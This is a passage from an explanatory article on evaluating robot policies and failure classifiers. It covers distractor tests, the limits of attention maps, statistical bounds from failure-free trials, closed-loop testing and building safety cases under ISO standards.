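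For real robots, *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* recommends staging failures of each expected kind during commissioning, before the robot starts work. The measured accuracy *p* can then determine what the robot does with its own diagnosis. In the paper's example, a correct repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one costs 11 including the second attempt, and a question to a person costs 3. The person's answer is correct 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. On average,

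cost of acting = 11 − 10*p*, and cost of asking = 6 − 1.5*p*,

so asking is cheaper when *p* is below about 0.59. By these figures, a robot that trusted the placement classifier's 0.998 would expect to pay about 1 unit per failure. If someone then moved the camera and accuracy dropped to 0.605, it would pay almost 5.

### Changing the cues that a policy sees

The same approach works for policies, which output movements instead of classes. In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained policies using ACT, a widely used design, on 100 clean demonstrations of a simulated arm picking up an object and putting it in a container, with both in random positions. They then added competing objects and containers that matched the correct ones in colour, shape or neither, and measured picking, lifting and placing separately.

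In clean scenes, the policies succeeded 99.7% of the time. With three extra objects of the same colour as the target, they picked the right object only 39.2% of the time. After picking it, they lifted it 93.8% of the time and then placed it correctly 95.5% of the time. With two extra containers of the same shape, they still picked the right object 97.5% of the time, but correct placement fell to 33.9%. So the policies could still perform the movements but often chose the wrong target, and they seemed to recognise objects mostly by colour and containers mostly by shape. Chavan and colleagues caution that this pattern may be specific to the objects they used, because they didn't test every combination of colour and shape.

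Based on these results, the researchers tried to repair the policy by pasting artificial competitors into the training images, which raised success in scenes with a full mix of competitors from 14.0% to 64.0%. A more elaborate version reached 88.5%, but it also received a small picture of the target, which the original policy lacked. To check whether this picture guided the policy's choice, the researchers replaced it with a picture of a competitor in a separate test with cups. The policy then chose the wrong cup 35–91% of the time, up from 0–1%. This is much stronger evidence than an attention map, and Chavan and colleagues treat their own attention maps as diagnostic aids, not as proof of a cause.

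They also report that the policy whose activations changed least when competitors appeared was not the most robust, although that would have been a reasonable guess. During placement, the activations of the policy trained with pasted competitors changed by a cosine distance of 0.001, compared with 0.013 for the more elaborate version. The first policy placed the object correctly only 66.3% of the time, compared with 100% for the other. Its activations were steadier, but they distinguished less clearly between a container on the left and one on the right.

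*Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents attention maps alongside counts of what a real two-armed robot packed. It compares two policies trained from the same starting model, one on standard demonstrations and the other on demonstrations in which a second person kept disturbing the scene. When told to pack a stuffed yak, the standard policy packed a bag of chips instead in 11 of 20 trials, while the other policy packed an item that the instruction didn't name in 3 of 20. After both policies had trained further on their own successful runs, the standard policy knocked over or dropped a bottle of hand soap in 12 of 20 trials, and in 6 of these it went on to pack the chewing gum. The other policy no longer packed any items that the instruction didn't name.

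The attention maps are consistent with these counts. In the runs the paper shows, the policy trained on disturbed scenes directed its attention from the item's name to the item, while the standard policy's attention was spread out or fell elsewhere. Kshitiz and colleagues conclude that the standard policy appears to rely on spurious aspects of the scene. The counts support the claim that it often packs the wrong item, but neither the counts nor a few selected maps show which aspect of the scene causes the error. Swapping the positions of the yak and the chips would help identify it. If the policy still packs the chips, it probably favors the bag itself or can grip it more easily. If it packs the yak instead, it probably relies on location.

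### What a run of successful trials can establish

Once engineers have repaired a fault, they will want to know how rare the remaining failures are. Suppose the robot fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

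(1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A robot that fails three times in a hundred can still complete a hundred trials without failing. If each trial takes five minutes, the time limit that Kshitiz and colleagues set for packing on the real robot, 3,000 trials take 250 hours. The team also has to restart the count whenever it retrains the classifier, because the earlier trials tested a different one.

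Robot studies usually report few trials. Kshitiz and colleagues report that the better packing policy succeeded in 17 of 20 trials after further training, with a 95% interval of 64.0% to 94.8% for its success rate. Its failure rate could therefore be anywhere from about one in twenty to about one in three.

The calculation also depends on observers agreeing about what counts as a failure. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe a robot that poured ice into a sink, hesitated and then tipped the cup over while putting it down. Two of the three observers counted this as a failure and one as a success. In 100 otherwise successful trials, counting one such disputed trial as a failure raises the upper bound from 3% to almost 5%. The researchers recommend that the person who designed the behaviour write detailed criteria in advance and that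 someone else do the scoring. For comparisons of two policies, they also recommend alternating between them without telling the scorer which one is running.

Trials must also resemble the robot's work. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies from the same five starting arrangements, with five runs from each. The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs overall. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements, so the weaker policy must have succeeded in only 3 of 10 runs from the other two. A tester who used only the first three arrangements would have seen either policy succeed in all 15 runs.

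### Directing trials to a suspect condition

An explanation can make trials much more informative by indicating which conditions to test. Suppose secure grasps on grey mats make up 5% of a robot's work. A hundred randomly chosen trials will include about five of them, and if all five succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate for that condition is 45%, at 95% confidence. If the engineer runs all 100 trials on grey mats and they all succeed, the bound is 3%. Either approach would reveal a fault that occurs every time. But a fault that affects a tenth of these grasps has a 59% chance of not appearing in five trials and almost no chance of not appearing in 100.

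The failure rate from such trials is not the robot's overall failure rate, because the engineer has chosen difficult cases on purpose. To get the overall rate, each condition has to count in proportion to how often it occurs:

*R* = Σ<sub>k</sub> *q*<sub>k</sub>*r*<sub>k</sub>,

where *r*<sub>k</sub> is the failure rate in condition *k* and *q*<sub>k</sub> is that condition's share of the work. Say the robot fails in 10 of 100 trials in the suspect condition and in 1 of 100 trials elsewhere. Simply pooling the trials gives 11 failures in 200, or 5.5%. If the suspect condition makes up 5% of the work, the correct estimate is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.45%. The pooled figure would be right only for a warehouse where half of the work falls under that condition.

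The upper bounds need the same weighting. A hundred trials on grey mats without a failure mean that this condition adds at most 0.05 × 3%, or 0.15 percentage points, to the overall failure rate. These trials don't cover the other 95% of the work, so the team still needs some randomly chosen trials, which might also reveal a failure that no explanation pointed to.

The shares can be hard to know before deployment. A team can estimate them by surveying the warehouse or recording images there before the robot starts making decisions. If the estimate is uncertain, the team can calculate *R* for a range of shares. The range may have to be wide. In the original mat example, mat and outcome disagreed in 2% of the collected pictures but in 50% of cases in the warehouse.

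### Why the final test needs a closed loop

The mat swap and the transfer check test a classifier by itself, on pictures or recordings. Attaoui and colleagues call this offline testing and distinguish it from online testing, in which the classifier runs as part of the whole system, for example in a driving simulator. Their clustering methods support only offline testing so far. Mitsioni and colleagues have not run an online test of their claim about how their cutting networks would behave during deployment.

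An offline test can't show how much harm an error does. Suppose a picking robot responds to the output "slips" by putting the object down and gripping it again. If the classifier rejected a secure grasp because of a random error, a second attempt usually solves the problem. If a grey mat caused the error, the second attempt fails in the same way because the mat is still there, and the robot may keep picking up and putting down the same object until someone stops it.

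Closed-loop trials can also show that a robot recovers from its mistakes. Kshitiz and colleagues gave their policies up to six minutes for each simulated packing task. In one comparison, of the runs still unfinished after four minutes, the better policy completed 12.0% in the last two minutes and the standard policy completed 4.6%. Comparing a policy's movements with recorded demonstrations would not have measured this ability.

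Recording the stage at which each run fails helps engineers check a suspected failure. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe a pancake-making policy that completed only 4 of 23 runs. It picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time, but usually failed to lift the pancake afterwards. An engineer could use these results to reject an explanation that had predicted trouble with the flip, even if the policy had failed about as often as expected.

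Testing naturally starts in simulation, especially when a failure could injure someone, but the failure rates measured there may not carry over to the real robot. With a full mix of competing objects and containers, Chavan and colleagues' standard, unmodified policies succeeded in 39.5% of simulated runs on an easier task with a fixed container and 14.0% on a harder one. On a real arm, they failed all 20 trials of each task. A more elaborate version did better in simulation and also on the real arm, where it succeeded in 13 of 20 trials on the easier task and 12 of 20 on the harder one. The simulation therefore ranked the two versions correctly, but its success rates were far too high for both.

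### How the evidence enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. It divides a broad claim into narrower ones that people can check. For the picking robot, one narrower claim might be that mat colour doesn't cause it to reject good grasps or accept bad ones. The evidence would include the mat-swap results, the grey-mat trials and their upper bound, a survey of the warehouse's mats, and closed-loop trials with the complete robot. The case should also state its assumptions, such as the camera's position.

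In such an argument, an attribution map that highlights the gripper isn't good evidence that the classifier ignores the mat, because the map may not reflect what the classifier uses. But the team can use the map to document why it chose to test some conditions and not others.

Functional safety standards also require the team to judge how much each failure matters and to choose countermeasures. In an example from Attaoui and colleagues, a system that checks whether a child has been left in a car may often misclassify a child seat with a bag in it, but this causes a false alarm, not a hazard. Misclassifying a driver's gaze may be more serious, because the car may then fail to notice that the driver isn't watching the road. If retraining doesn't solve a problem, engineers can add another component, such as a radar sensor.

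Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are especially relevant to road vehicles. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example because the perception software can't cope with a situation. It includes both hazardous scenarios that developers already know about and unknown ones, which they have to look for. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) applies to safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It addresses the risk that an AI system's inadequate outputs make the whole vehicle behave unsafely, so good results for the classifier alone would not be enough.

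ISO describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to build a "convincing safety assurance claim for the absence of unreasonable risk". The document focuses on machine learning but doesn't cover the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks, so a team would have to justify its own choice of tests, such as the mat swap or the 25% limit. A warehouse picking robot falls outside the scope of both documents, but its developers could organise their argument in a similar way.

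A safety case also needs updating when conditions change. After someone reorganised the laboratory, Kress-Gazit and colleagues retested one of their shirt-folding policies from four of the original starting arrangements. It had succeeded in 13 of 20 earlier runs from these arrangements but failed all eight new ones. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* recommends measuring accuracy again whenever the model, the environment or the costs change. A delivery of new mats would be enough reason to repeat the measurement for the picking robot.
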